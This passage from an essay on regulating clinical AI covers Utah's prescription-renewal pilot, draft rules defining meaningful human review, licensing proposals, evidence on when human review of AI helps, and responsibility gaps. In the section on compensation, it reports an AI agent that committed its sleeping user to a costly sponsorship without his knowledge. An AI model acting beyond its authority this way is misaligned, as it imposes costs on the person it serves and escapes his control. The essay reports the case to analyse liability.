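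Other doctors and consumer advocates have supported the board. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Public Citizen (2026) argued that renewals cannot safely be treated as low-risk administrative work.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a fuller answer in its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026). Critics wanted the AI to see each patient's full health record, which might show that the patient's kidneys were failing or that another doctor had stopped the drug. The office accepted that a full record is better than a list of prescriptions, especially for the long-term conditions Doctronic handles. But it also described how renewals ordinarily happen. A doctor covering for a colleague often works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may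 supply an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, without asking the prescriber. Online clinics renew drugs for patients they have never met.

The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, but let them decline both. A strict requirement would have excluded some of the people whom the pilot might help most, since about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider.

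The board compared the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient every time, while the office compared it with what doctors and pharmacists actually do. The office's comparison is the better test of whether patients will be worse off. But it doesn't show that hurried renewals are good enough, and a state that discovers doctors approving drugs from a queue has a reason to look into that practice as well as to automate it.

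In the memorandum, the office also in effect conceded to the board that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, even if it is usually an easy one. The office had earlier described renewals as the kind of administrative work that slows clinics down. Doctronic's terms of service included a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and another capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals because, it said, Doctronic was in practice "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure".

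The office also tightened the rules on riskier drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days.

When a disclaimer is removed, courts still have to decide who pays for the AI's mistakes. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the AI, but Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not settled whether the company is liable as a doctor would be, mostly because no one had brought them the question.

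In October, Utah approved three more health AI pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). About 40 more proposals were waiting, according to the slides for the board.

### Utah's draft rules for clinical AI

On 24 November 2026, Utah's AI office and a state legislator, Dave Shallenberger, posted a draft law for the 2027 session and asked for comments. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes it in detail. The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes by what a system does before a clinician decides.

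| Class | What the system does | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides | No special agreement with the state |
| Directive | Takes a clinical action before a provider reviews it, following an approved written protocol | A temporary agreement with the state |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | A temporary agreement with the state |

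A system's accuracy does not affect its class. If the hospital's scan-reading AI suggests diagnoses to a radiologist, it is assistive whether it is right 80% or 99% of the time. Better results might persuade the state to offer or renew an agreement, but they could not make an autonomous system assistive.

Under the draft, meaningful review means that a licensed provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, and has the authority to change or reject it. Five arrangements do not count:

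- The provider checks only a sample of the outputs.
- The provider checks an output after it has reached the patient.
- Someone confirms only that the system ran or that a form is complete.
- The output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it.
- The clinician is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each output properly.

This is much more precise than Texas's duty to review. In April, Utah officials described random sampling in the Doctronic pilot as a form of continued clinical oversight, but under the draft neither sampling nor a check after the event would count as meaningful review. Even the pilot's present checks could fall short if doctors had to rely on the information the AI collected, since reviewers wanted to know more in 9% of the early recommendations. A doctor who can hold the renewal until the laboratory results arrive would probably meet the draft's standard.

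The exclusion of outputs that go ahead by default matters because the reviewer may be absent. Suppose the hospital's AI sends prescription renewals to the pharmacy at five o'clock unless a doctor objects. A doctor called away to an emergency at four would then have approved them all without seeing any. If the doctor must actively approve the renewals, they wait until the doctor returns, which is inconvenient but shows that no one has looked at them.

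Regulators would find it harder to police whether a clinician has too little time. A doctor who does nothing else for 40 hours a week can give 200 renewals 12 minutes each, or 2,400 renewals one minute each. One minute may be enough for a vitamin tablet but far too little for a blood thinner. A regulator would have to set limits for each kind of work, and hospitals would have a financial reason to argue for high limits. The definition is also stricter than the test in *Mazur*, which a solicitor can sometimes meet by checking only a sample of routine claims.

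Hospitals would have to record which version of each AI tool they run, its class, the patients they use it on, and who may act on its output. They would also record whom they notify of failures and who handles legal claims. The state would enforce these duties through the hospital's own licence. Nobody could require clinicians to use an AI tool as a condition of their licence, payment or employment.

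The rules on liability depend on whether a clinician reviews the output first. Using AI, or not using it, would not by itself be negligent. If a clinician acts on a wrong output, the court presumes that the clinician met the standard of care, unless the system showed something that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient can defeat this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the mistake. The presumption does not protect the developer or the hospital, which may have chosen the wrong system or failed to monitor it.

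When a system acts before any clinician reviews its output, whoever controls it counts as a health care provider, and patients can sue them for malpractice. Controllers include the developer and anyone else who can, legally or in practice, put the system into use, change its settings or switch it off. An injured patient may claim all the damages from any one controller, and no agreement with the state can waive malpractice liability.

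This seems a good answer to the problem of having no negligent contractor. A court could hold the controller to the standard of a health care provider, so a patient would not have to find a careless programmer. But the stricter rule applies only when nobody reviews the output first, which gives companies a reason to put a clinician nominally in charge. The five exclusions make this harder. For example, a company that hired one doctor to approve thousands of outputs a day would have no meaningful review and would remain liable as a provider.

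### Licensing a provider or a function

Utah's agreements are temporary, and the state's slides list several permanent schemes that could replace them. One is modelled on the path to becoming a doctor. The AI would go through training evaluated by the federal Food and Drug Administration, then a "digital residency" under state supervision, and after that would be subject to the licensing division's ordinary enforcement. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. Bressman doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

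The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, has drafted a model law, the AI Clinical Services Act, that would license companies to deliver care through AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes version 2.1, from September 2026. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa. Under version 2.1, licensed companies could use fully autonomous AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a person supervising each case. A company would hold a provisional licence for two years and qualify for a full one when its performance met or exceeded that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".

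The Cicero Institute bases its case for *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) on access and competence. The version published in August treats doctor shortages and long waits as harms that delay would prolong, and it preserves the patient's right to ask for human review. The access argument is serious because a mediocre AI could be better than a doctor whom the patient can't see for three months. A fair comparison therefore has to include the patients who currently get no care.

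The comparison with a prudent provider is ambiguous, because lawyers use that phrase to judge what somebody did in one case, but a licensing authority has to judge performance over thousands. In the earlier invented example, the AI missed half as many tumours as the radiologists but made twice as many mistakes that no competent radiologist would make. It exceeds the human standard if the authority counts all errors, but not if it counts only negligent ones. The authority would have to choose, and its choice could decide whether the company got a licence. In either case, the test is a version of the better-decider rule with a fixed pass mark, so it would gradually reserve fewer decisions to humans.

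The procedure also favours approval. If the state doesn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company automatically gets a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. A short deadline protects companies from officials who never reply, a real danger for newcomers. But an agency may miss the deadline because it is understaffed, which is not evidence that the AI is competent. A refund of the fee or a court order would put pressure on the agency without exposing patients to an unexamined system.

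A rule that materially restricts what licensed AI providers may do could take effect only if two-thirds of an advisory board approved it. In the August version, the governor appoints all nine board members and can remove them at will. Four are health professionals, one represents the public, and four are experts in fields such as health technology, AI, ethics or patient safety. Approval would take six votes, so the four experts could block a restriction even if all the other members supported it.

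The institute defends this rule as a protection against professions that use regulation to keep out competitors, and the North Carolina dentists did use it that way. But the rule makes restrictions hard to adopt whatever their motive, including one that followed a series of deaths. Nonalgorithmic points out that the bill's two-thirds rule, its cap on some damages and its insurance mandates also serve the economic interests of AI companies.

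The American Medical Association (AMA) published a rival framework on 13 October 2026. Under it, AI systems would gain clinical authority through evidence and keep it by continuing to perform well. A footnote defines the AMA's term "licensure" as permission "to operate in a defined clinical capacity", not a licence to practise medicine. The AMA would therefore authorise a function, such as renewing blood-pressure prescriptions, rather than license a provider, as the Cicero Institute would.

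If the state has authorised a company's AI only to renew prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs, the company needs new evidence before the AI may adjust a dose. A provider's licence could cover both tasks, as a doctor's does. The institute's August draft narrows such a licence somewhat by setting levels of autonomy and distinguishing chronic from critical conditions, but each category still covers a great many tasks.

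Authorising specific functions seems safer for now than granting AI a general licence, because an AI's success at one task may reveal little about its performance at the next. A general licence works tolerably well for doctors because they have all had similar training, and because hospitals and insurers stop them from straying too far outside their specialties. However, a regulator would have to define the limits of every function, and the dispute in Utah shows how hard that can be even for a refill. Licensing either functions or providers would also require better tests. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that passing an examination like a doctor's is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because a model can answer test questions well and still behave unpredictably with patients.

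The AMA's approach doesn't permanently reserve anything to doctors either. If authority depends on demonstrated performance, AI may carry out any function it performs well enough. Some members have wanted a stricter rule. In March, Tyroch (2026) proposed in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* that the AMA draft laws to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care, and to prevent "independent licensure" for AI providers. Her rule would apply however much AI improved, but the resolution doesn't explain why it should.

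England's Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield, a debt-recovery law firm whose software does most of the work, in 2025, and no statute had to be changed. The SRA licensed a company, as the Cicero Institute's model act would. But it required named solicitors to be accountable for everything the software produces, whereas the model act would protect the physician each company names as medical director from automatic professional liability for the AI's output.

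The SRA also requires Garfield to get the client's approval before each step, and it bars the software from proposing case law because language models sometimes invent cases. As models become more reliable, the SRA could drop the restriction on case law without weakening the rule that a solicitor is responsible for the work.

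## Competence as a reason for human decision

Illinois's stated reason for banning AI therapists, Arrow's defence of medical licences and the Cicero Institute's pass mark for AI companies all depend on who does the work well. The argument for keeping a particular decision with people has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever makes a decision better should make it.
2. People make this decision better than AI does.
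3. So people should make it.

The rule that the better decider should decide is not a stable reason for reserving decisions to humans, because it requires the AI to decide if the AI becomes better. Radiologists who have always said that only they should read scans, because patients deserve the most accurate reading, would then have to give up the rule or show that accuracy was never their only reason. If the radiologists and the AI do equally well, the rule favours neither, and the hospital will presumably choose the cheaper.

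Whether the second premise is true depends on which people it refers to. A professor of radiology who can beat the AI is probably not on duty at three in the morning, and the emergency-department study showed how much clinicians with the same licence differ. People also tend to demand evidence about machines but take human skill for granted. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence* satirizes this by imagining a world that has always used algorithms and is nervously considering letting humans decide. It cites real evidence that when pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.63, where perfect consistency would give 1. A hospital that has never measured its own radiologists' performance doesn't know whether the second premise is true of them.

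### Having a person check the AI

Many people who accept that an AI is better than a doctor still want a doctor to check its answers. This compromise isn't necessarily safe, because the doctor can change right answers as well as wrong ones.

Let the AI err at rate *a*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. The errors left after review are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

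combined error = *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*s*

Review helps only if this is lower than *a*, which happens when *a* is above *s*/(*c* + *s*).

Suppose a radiologist corrects 60% of an AI's errors but spoils 2% of its right answers. Review then reduces errors only if the AI's error rate is above about 3.2%. If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 scans wrong, the radiologist corrects 60 of those and spoils 18 of the other 900, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5.8%. If a later version gets only 10 wrong, the radiologist corrects 6 and spoils about 20, so the error rate rises from 1% to about 2.4%. The radiologist is as good as before, but review now adds errors because the AI leaves far fewer to correct.

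A more cautious reviewer stays useful for longer. If the radiologist wrongly overruled only 0.1% of the AI's right answers, the break-even point would fall to about 0.17%. The hospital could try to achieve this by requiring a colleague to agree before anyone overrules the AI, though the radiologist might then also let more of the AI's errors through.

Real reviewers may do much worse than the one in this example. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The experimenters had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 20% when it was wrong. In the formula's terms, they corrected 20% of the errors and spoiled 20% of the right answers, so their review would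 help only if the AI was wrong more than about half the time. Very experienced readers corrected 46% and spoiled 18%, so their break-even point was about 28%. The readers had to choose an exact category on a graded scale, so some of these mistakes were probably small, and no hospital would buy an AI that was wrong so often. But the experiment shows that how well a reviewer reads scans alone is a poor guide to how many of an AI's errors they will catch.

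The formula also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. In cancer screening they aren't, since a missed tumour may kill someone and a false alarm usually means another test and two weeks of worry. If the errors a reviewer corrects are on average *k* times as harmful as the ones they introduce, the break-even point becomes *s*/(*kc* + *s*). With the original radiologist and *k* = 10, it falls to about 0.33%. Review of the AI that errs 1% of the time is then worthwhile, even though it more than doubles the number of errors, because it replaces 6 missed tumours with 20 false alarms. If the reviewer's own errors are ten times as harmful, review helps only if the AI is wrong more than a quarter of the time. The managers therefore need to know which kinds of mistake their reviewers correct and which they make.

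Whether a reviewer's extra knowledge matters also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the AI puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 60%, and a radiologist's opinion lowers it to 30%. If missing the disease is five times as bad as treating a healthy person, the hospital should treat anyone whose chance is above one in six, so it treats this patient either way. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half and the radiologist's opinion changes the treatment. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, tested this idea on 500 chest X-rays, with five radiologists and five conditions, which made 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. With the X-rays, the AI and the radiologists' opinions unchanged, the radiologist's opinion had value for the decision in all 25 combinations when both mistakes were equally bad, but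 in only 7 when a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss.

A hospital that wants to stop reviewing a task needs evidence that the AI's error rate is below the break-even point *q*, the rate below which skipping review is acceptable. As a rule of thumb, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests requiring about 3/*q* checks of outputs from that task, with no errors found. If the AI erred at rate *q*, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. A break-even point of 3.2% requires about 93 clean checks, and one of 0.33% requires about 900. The checks have to compare the outputs with something more reliable than the reviewer's opinion, such as biopsy results.

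### How people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare unlike tasks. Combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

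In over 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If they are right, human review works best when the AI is weaker than the person, which is when the hospital needs review least.

Most of those systems were older and narrower than today's. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents find the experiments and extract the results. It covers 420 papers about generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and shows much the same pattern. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. But only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons with people alone came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. A hospital can therefore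 use most of this research to decide whether its doctors should use AI, but not to judge whether the AI would do as well without them. For example, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI help and 65% without. That is a good reason to give doctors the tool, but it doesn't show how the tool would have scored alone.

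Two diagnostic trials did make the full comparison. In the first, which Sánchez describes, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half the doctors use GPT-4. In the second, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested 70 doctors with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its assessment with the doctor's and point out where the two differed. The table shows the scores from both trials alongside those from two of the older experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss.

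| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Diagnosis with ordinary GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis with the GPT-4 set up to collaborate | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |

The collaborative version closed most of the gap, and the remaining shortfall could be due to chance, so better design can evidently reduce the damage. The AI alone scored 90%, according to the trial's abstract. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who wrote down their own first scored 82%, a difference that could also be due to chance. But the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to patients. Mock jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who had read the scan alone first, so the routine that best protects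 a hospital in court may not be the best one for its patients.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.4, could help 101 doctors write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. AI help improved the plans, but the assisted plans still scored below those of leading models working alone, partly because the doctors left out many of the AI's good suggestions. Adding all the AI's suggestions to the doctors' own plans would have produced better plans than either the doctors or the AI did, so the doctors knew useful things that the AI had missed. But a program could have merged the two lists, which shows that a person can improve a decision without being the one who makes it.

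The evidence from breast screening is more favourable to keeping a radiologist. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two radiologists, and had 44% less reading to do. That trial did not test AI alone, but another, ScreenTrustCAD, did. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The radiologist may have added a little, though the margins of error overlap. These trials also involved large numbers of real patients, whereas the diagnosis trials used written cases.

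Stronger models have since replaced most of the AI systems in these studies. That has presumably raised the scores for AI alone, but the scores for people working with AI may not have risen as much.

### Hard and unfamiliar cases

The hospital could let the AI decide when it is confident and send the rest to a person, instead of having a doctor check everything. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) designed such a system for kidneys from dead donors. Under American rules, officials offer each kidney to patients in order of priority. Nearly 30% of recovered kidneys are never transplanted, often because they deteriorate while doctors for one patient after another turn them down. Officials can rescue a kidney by offering it out of order, but this is unfair to the patients they skip.

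The system estimates the chance that somebody will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. If the chance is below two-thirds, it recommends offering the kidney out of order. Two simple models each give a range for the chance, and a model's result counts only if its whole range is on one side of the threshold. If neither result counts, or the two disagree, the system defers. In a test on 21,574 past kidneys, it decided 93.5% of cases and deferred on the rest.

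The deferred kidneys are supposed to go to "a human or a more complex model", but in the study they all went to a more complex model. It was correct on 70% of them, compared with 85% of the kidneys on which both simple models had agreed. The study shows that an AI can identify cases it is likely to get wrong, but not that people would do better on them. With more data, the ranges would narrow and the deferred share would probably shrink.

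Researchers have tested people on an AI's hard cases, with discouraging results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 online participants on questions about facts, long documents and deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time. On another 8.9% of questions, the AI was wrong and the people were right, so deferring to people on exactly those questions would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. Using the confidence of both the AI and the people, the researchers reached at most 69.3%. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Even on the questions where it was least confident, it got 37.7% right, compared with 28.4% for people working alone.

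Those participants were not experts, and specialists would surely do better in their own field. But cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for specialists too. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model that gave good advice overall and weaker advice in complex cases. Doctors who treated complex cases without its advice chose the best option only 47.1% of the time.

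Choosing which parts of a case need a person may work better than choosing whole cases. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the review of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. They predicted a paper's score almost as well with human opinions on three aspects as with all ten. They chose the aspects where human opinion both mattered to the score and was hard to predict from the AI's opinion. However, the score was the human reviewers' own average, so human opinion was bound to help predict it. It would not be guaranteed to help a hospital predict whether a tumour is malignant.

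People may still have an advantage over AI in cases that are unfamiliar rather than merely hard. When Covid first appeared, no AI had learned from scans of patients who had it, and hardly any radiologist outside Wuhan had seen such a scan either, but a doctor could examine the patient or telephone a colleague in another city. There won't be enough evidence about whether doctors or AI do better with a new disease until it is no longer new, and a hospital could reasonably keep such cases with doctors until then. This gives people a continuing role, but the decisions it covers will keep changing. It also depends on somebody noticing that a case is unfamiliar, which an overconfident AI may fail to do.

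### Errors shared by every copy

Radiologists have slightly different blind spots, so a second one can catch what the first missed. If many hospitals use the same AI, a patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital may get the same mistake again, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes in total.

Something similar happens when AI reviews scientific papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. A human reviewer therefore adds much more variety to a panel of AIs than another AI does.

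The possibility that people make different errors from models is a better reason for involving them than average accuracy, because a reviewer who is worse overall can still catch what the others all miss. Using a mix of models can also provide this variety. In the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different developers did better than one developer's models checking their own work. As with human reviewers, the benefit depends on whether the errors differ, and models trained on much the same data may share more errors than their developers realise.

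Having a person review every case also does not reliably reveal errors that recur across cases. Sánchez describes a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been seeing those alerts, but one patient at a time. Another widely used program chose patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, the program passed over many Black patients who needed help, which no doctor could have seen from a single patient's score.

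The hospital would do better to compare the AI with independent readings of a random sample. If it handles 50,000 scans a year and radiologists read 1,000 of them without seeing the AI's answer, a flaw that affects one scan in a hundred should appear about ten times in the sample. Utah's draft law is right that sampling isn't meaningful review of the patients outside the sample, but it is an efficient way to find a flaw that affects all of them. The radiologists then measure the AI's performance, and the AI can go on deciding the other 49,000 cases.

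### Keeping human skill

If people stop making decisions, they may lose the ability to make them. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. That is a large fall in a short time, but differences between the patients in the two periods may explain some of it.

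*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the AI and in 27.2% after they stopped using it. The inexperienced doctors improved while using it, but the improvement did not clearly last. The AI had made almost no difference to the experienced doctors while they were using it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

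Experiments outside medicine give more reason to worry. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading test with 168 people. After researchers took the AI away, those who had used it solved 76% of the remaining problems, compared with 89% for those who never had it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and that those who made more effort themselves improved more. The people who asked for help may have been struggling anyway, but the result is consistent with the reading test.

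A hospital needs skilled radiologists if it wants them to audit the AI, handle new diseases or take over when the system fails. That doesn't mean they must decide ordinary cases, because they can practice by reading a scan, writing down an answer and then comparing it with the AI's, while the patient gets whichever answer is more reliable. Radiologists might try less hard if they knew their answers didn't count, so the hospital would have to score them or motivate them in some other way. But if it let them decide purely for practice after the AI had become clearly better, it would be training its staff by giving patients less reliable diagnoses.

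### Decisions with no agreed measure

All of this assumes someone can tell which answer was better. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) thinks the lasting division is between decisions about facts and decisions that require judgment. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, and he would take the more accurate machine "in a second". What a country's immigration policy should be depends on what its people value, and he expects such questions to stay with humans. He doesn't expect people and machines to keep sharing factual tasks. In chess, a good player with a good computer could for a while beat any computer alone, but now the best computer wins.

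The distinction is useful because "outperform" has no clear meaning without an agreed measure. Nobody can say, for example, that an AI's immigration policy is 4% more accurate than a minister's. But most hospital decisions involve both facts and values, and often a single number depends on both. Pollack and colleagues set the kidney system's threshold at two-thirds by treating a wasted kidney as twice as bad as unfairly skipping the patients at the front of the queue. If the two were equally bad, the threshold would be one half, and a kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance would stay in the queue instead of leaving it. More accurate predictions would not help anyone choose between those thresholds.

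Somebody has to make that choice, but perhaps only once. After a transplant authority has set the threshold, applying it to the next 20,000 kidneys only requires prediction. Schneier accepts this, since he imagines people working out the rules and machines applying them and returning the hard cases to people. His distinction may therefore reserve far fewer decisions for humans than it first seems to. It would reserve individual cases only where no rule made in advance could cover what matters, as when an 84-year-old has to decide whether six more months of life are worth an operation.

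A deeper problem with the distinction is that Schneier's claim that justice is "inherently a human quality" could mean two things. If it means that people are better at justice than machines, it is another claim about competence and could turn out to be false. Keith Douglas, a reader of his blog, asked what to do when somebody claims that a system is better at ethics, and pointed out that people once thought grandmaster chess was beyond machines. Another reader noted that people's answers about what is right can depend on whether it is before or after lunch. If Schneier means instead that justice has to come from people however well a machine might do, he may be right, but the reason is no longer competence.

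Without a measure of how good an immigration policy is, nobody can show whether ministers or an AI would make better policy, so the second premise of the competence argument has no support. A person who wants ministers to decide needs some other reason, such as that voters chose them.

### What trustees may delegate

Trust law has already had to separate competence from other reasons for requiring someone to decide in person. Under American law, trustees, who hold property for the benefit of others, traditionally could not delegate the choice of investments. They could pay a broker to buy shares, but they had to choose the shares themselves.

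The rule against trustees delegating investment decisions was tolerable when many trusts held little more than the family's land. It became harder to defend once a typical trust held a portfolio of shares and bonds, which a relative or family lawyer was unlikely to manage as well as a professional. The law professor John Langbein argued for reversing the rule in "Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law" (1994). He also helped draft the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of the same year, a model law that most states have adopted. It allows trustees to delegate investment, but they must take care in choosing the manager, setting the terms and reviewing the results.

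England made a similar change in the Trustee Act 2000, with exceptions in section 11. Trustees of a private trust may not use the Act's general power of delegation to let an agent decide whether or how to distribute the trust's assets, whether a payment should come out of income or capital, or who should become a trustee.

Suppose a mother leaves money in trust for her two children, to be divided as the trustees think fit. One child is ill and the other wants to start a business. An investment manager's results can be compared with the market's, but there is no similar benchmark for how well the trustees divide the money. The mother also chose these trustees, perhaps because they knew the children. They may take advice from people who know far more about illness or business, but they have to make the choice themselves. Competence explains why the law lets trustees delegate investment, but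 it can't easily explain why they must decide the distribution themselves.

The functions that English law keeps with trustees can sometimes be delegated. The person who sets up a trust can allow wider delegation, and an individual trustee can delegate all their discretions by power of attorney for up to a year, while remaining liable for what the substitute does. Unlike Essex County Council with its swimming lessons, trustees who choose and supervise an investment manager with proper care are not liable for the manager's mistakes. But they must first give the manager a written policy on how to invest in the trust's best interests, and keep that policy under review.

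## Responsibility as a reason for human decision

People who want a doctor to decide on every scan often argue that someone must be responsible if a patient dies, and that a machine can't be. This argument doesn't require the doctor to be better than the AI, so it could still hold as the AI becomes more accurate. But "responsible" can mean at least four things, and some of them don't require the responsible person to have made the decision. For example, a trustee who gives somebody else a power of attorney stays liable for what that person does.

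### Four things called responsibility

Suppose a hospital's AI classifies a scan as clear, no doctor looks at it, and the patient dies of a tumour that any competent radiologist would have seen. The family may want to know what caused the death, who owes them compensation, who deserves blame, and who is answerable to them for what happened.

Causes don't have to be people. The AI's report helped to cause the death, and so did the tumour and the managers' decision to use the system. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, prefers to say that harm comes about through AI, not that AI inflicts it. Kim argues that calling systems "autonomous" makes people underestimate how much control they still have over the risks. That is a useful warning to courts, but finding a person among the causes doesn't show that they behaved badly. It also gives no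 reason to reserve the final decision for a person, since the death would have had causes whether a person or an AI read the scan.

Compensation requires someone who can pay and is legally obliged to. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He bore some of the cost even though he had not made the commitment or known about it. California's AB 316 similarly prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy alone as a defence. Under the Legal Statement on AI harms, an English hospital would likewise remain liable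 to its patients. The payer need not have been involved in the harm. Since the 1970s, New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries from a public scheme, usually without asking who was at fault.

Blame is a judgment about how someone used their power to choose, so an insurer can't take it over. The family can fairly blame someone only if that person made a bad decision, either about the scan or earlier, such as buying an untested system.

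A company that lets an AI make decisions can answer for that policy through the people who adopted it, but it may have nobody who can answer for an individual decision. If the family asks why the hospital let an AI read scans alone, the managers can cite the trial results, the error rate and the alternatives they rejected. But if the family asks why this particular scan came back clear, the managers may know only that the system is usually right. A radiologist who had read the scan could say what they saw and how they interpreted it.

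### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). With one step that he left largely unstated, his argument runs as follows:

1. A person can justly bear responsibility for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. The people who make and operate a learning machine don't have that control over what it does in a particular case.
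3. The machine can't bear responsibility either.
4. So nobody can justly bear responsibility for some of the harm it does.

Philosophers call the requirement in the first premise the control condition. In Matthias's version, a person must know the relevant facts and be free to choose among alternatives. A nurse does not meet this condition if they give the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle, or if they see the mistake but have no way to stop the infusion.

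Matthias thinks the operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. The manual specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who uses the machine as directed accepts the consequences. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. No manual can do this for a machine that changes its own behaviour after delivery. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own settings since installation.

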